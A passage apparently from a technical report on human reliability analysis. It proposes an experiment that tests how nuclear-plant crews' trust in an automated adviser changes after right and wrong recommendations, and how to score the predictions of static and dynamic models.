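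Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, but an analyst can't apply a single correction factor to their results. In the Chosun data, students took 27% longer than operators to deal with the loss of feedwater but were 20% faster at the startup, so a correction based on one task would go in the wrong direction on the other. The same could happen with trust, for example if operators forgave a minor mistake more readily than students but reacted more strongly to one that threatened the core.

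Rare errors also make the models hard to test. With a human error probability (HEP) of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one error. Researchers can plant wrong recommendations to make the adviser's errors more frequent, but they can't plant an operator's error, such as rejecting good advice once in a thousand times. Each crew can also be tested only once on its response to a new adviser's first serious mistake, because afterwards the crew knows that the adviser can fail.

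The adviser may also change before the data are complete. If it makes 10 mistakes a year and the supplier updates it every six months, each version would give about five wrong recommendations. The analyst can't safely combine data from two versions if the new one makes different kinds of mistakes or gives more persuasive explanations. A worksheet's human error probabilities go out of date in the same way, but a trust model also has parameters for gaining, losing and acting on trust, and an update could change all of them.

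Analysts currently have little basis for giving a licensed operator a failure weight of 1.6 instead of 3, so they should run the simulation with a range of weights to see whether the plant's estimated risk changes.

### A head-to-head test

Neither empirical study compared static and dynamic predictions of reliance on automated advice. An experiment to compare them would need histories for which the two approaches make different predictions. In the design below, every crew receives five recommendations during a simulated leak. The fourth is always right and the fifth is always wrong, but the first three differ between groups. The last two columns give the trust that the experience model and the Beta model, both described earlier, predict just before the fourth recommendation.

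| Group | First three recommendations | Crew learns of the mistake | Experience model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right, right, right | No mistake | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| B | Right, right, wrong | Before the fourth | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | Right, right, wrong | After the fifth | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| D | Wrong, right, right | Before the second | 0.66 | 0.58 |

A worksheet with one fixed trust rating gives all four groups the same probability of following the fourth recommendation. Both trust models predict that group B will follow it less often than group A, and that group C will behave almost like A because its crews don't yet know about the mistake. Group D separates the two trust models, since trust depends on the order of events only in the experience model. The fifth recommendation shows whether crews that have lost trust are also better at resisting bad advice.

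The comparison should include five kinds of prediction:

- a worksheet with one trust rating;
- a careful worksheet with separate HEPs for different histories;
- a simulation with a changing trust state;
- the same simulation with trust frozen at its starting level;
- a regression that predicts reliance directly from the adviser's record.

The frozen version is essential because a simulation might beat a worksheet only by calculating stress and timing better. The frozen version would have that advantage too, so any improvement over it would have to come from the trust state.

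All the analysts would use results from some of the crews in groups A and B to set their parameters. They would then register their predictions for new crews in all four groups before anyone ran those sessions. Groups C and D matter most, because the analysts would have no data on either history. As in the American study, several teams should use each method, so that one skilled or careless team does not decide the result. The people who score the predictions should not know which method produced them.

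A simple score for a prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the crew followed the advice and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the simulation predicts that 47% of group B will follow the fourth recommendation and the worksheet predicts 76%. If half of the crews follow it, the average scores are 0.25 for the simulation and 0.32 for the worksheet. If 76% follow it, the scores are 0.27 for the simulation and 0.18 for the worksheet. The researchers should score the fourth and fifth recommendations separately, since a method could predict under-reliance well and over-reliance badly.

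Real crews can reach a good outcome by many paths, which makes controlled experiments difficult. In earlier experiments, the NRC dealt with this by having a member of the research team play the senior operator, and Watkins and colleagues recommend this method for keeping scenarios comparable. In a trust experiment, that person would have to avoid commenting on the adviser. Only half of the participants should rate their trust during the event, because being asked may change how they respond to the next recommendation. The software should also stay the same throughout.

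If crews follow advice with a probability equal to the trust values in the table, the researchers would need almost 160 crews in each group to tell A from B reliably. Most participants would therefore have to be students or individual operators on a simplified simulator such as Rancor. The researchers could then test a smaller number of licensed crews on a full simulator to see whether the method that predicted best in the first group also does so for the people it is meant to describe. Repeating the test with the old parameters after a software update would show how long analysts could keep using those parameters.
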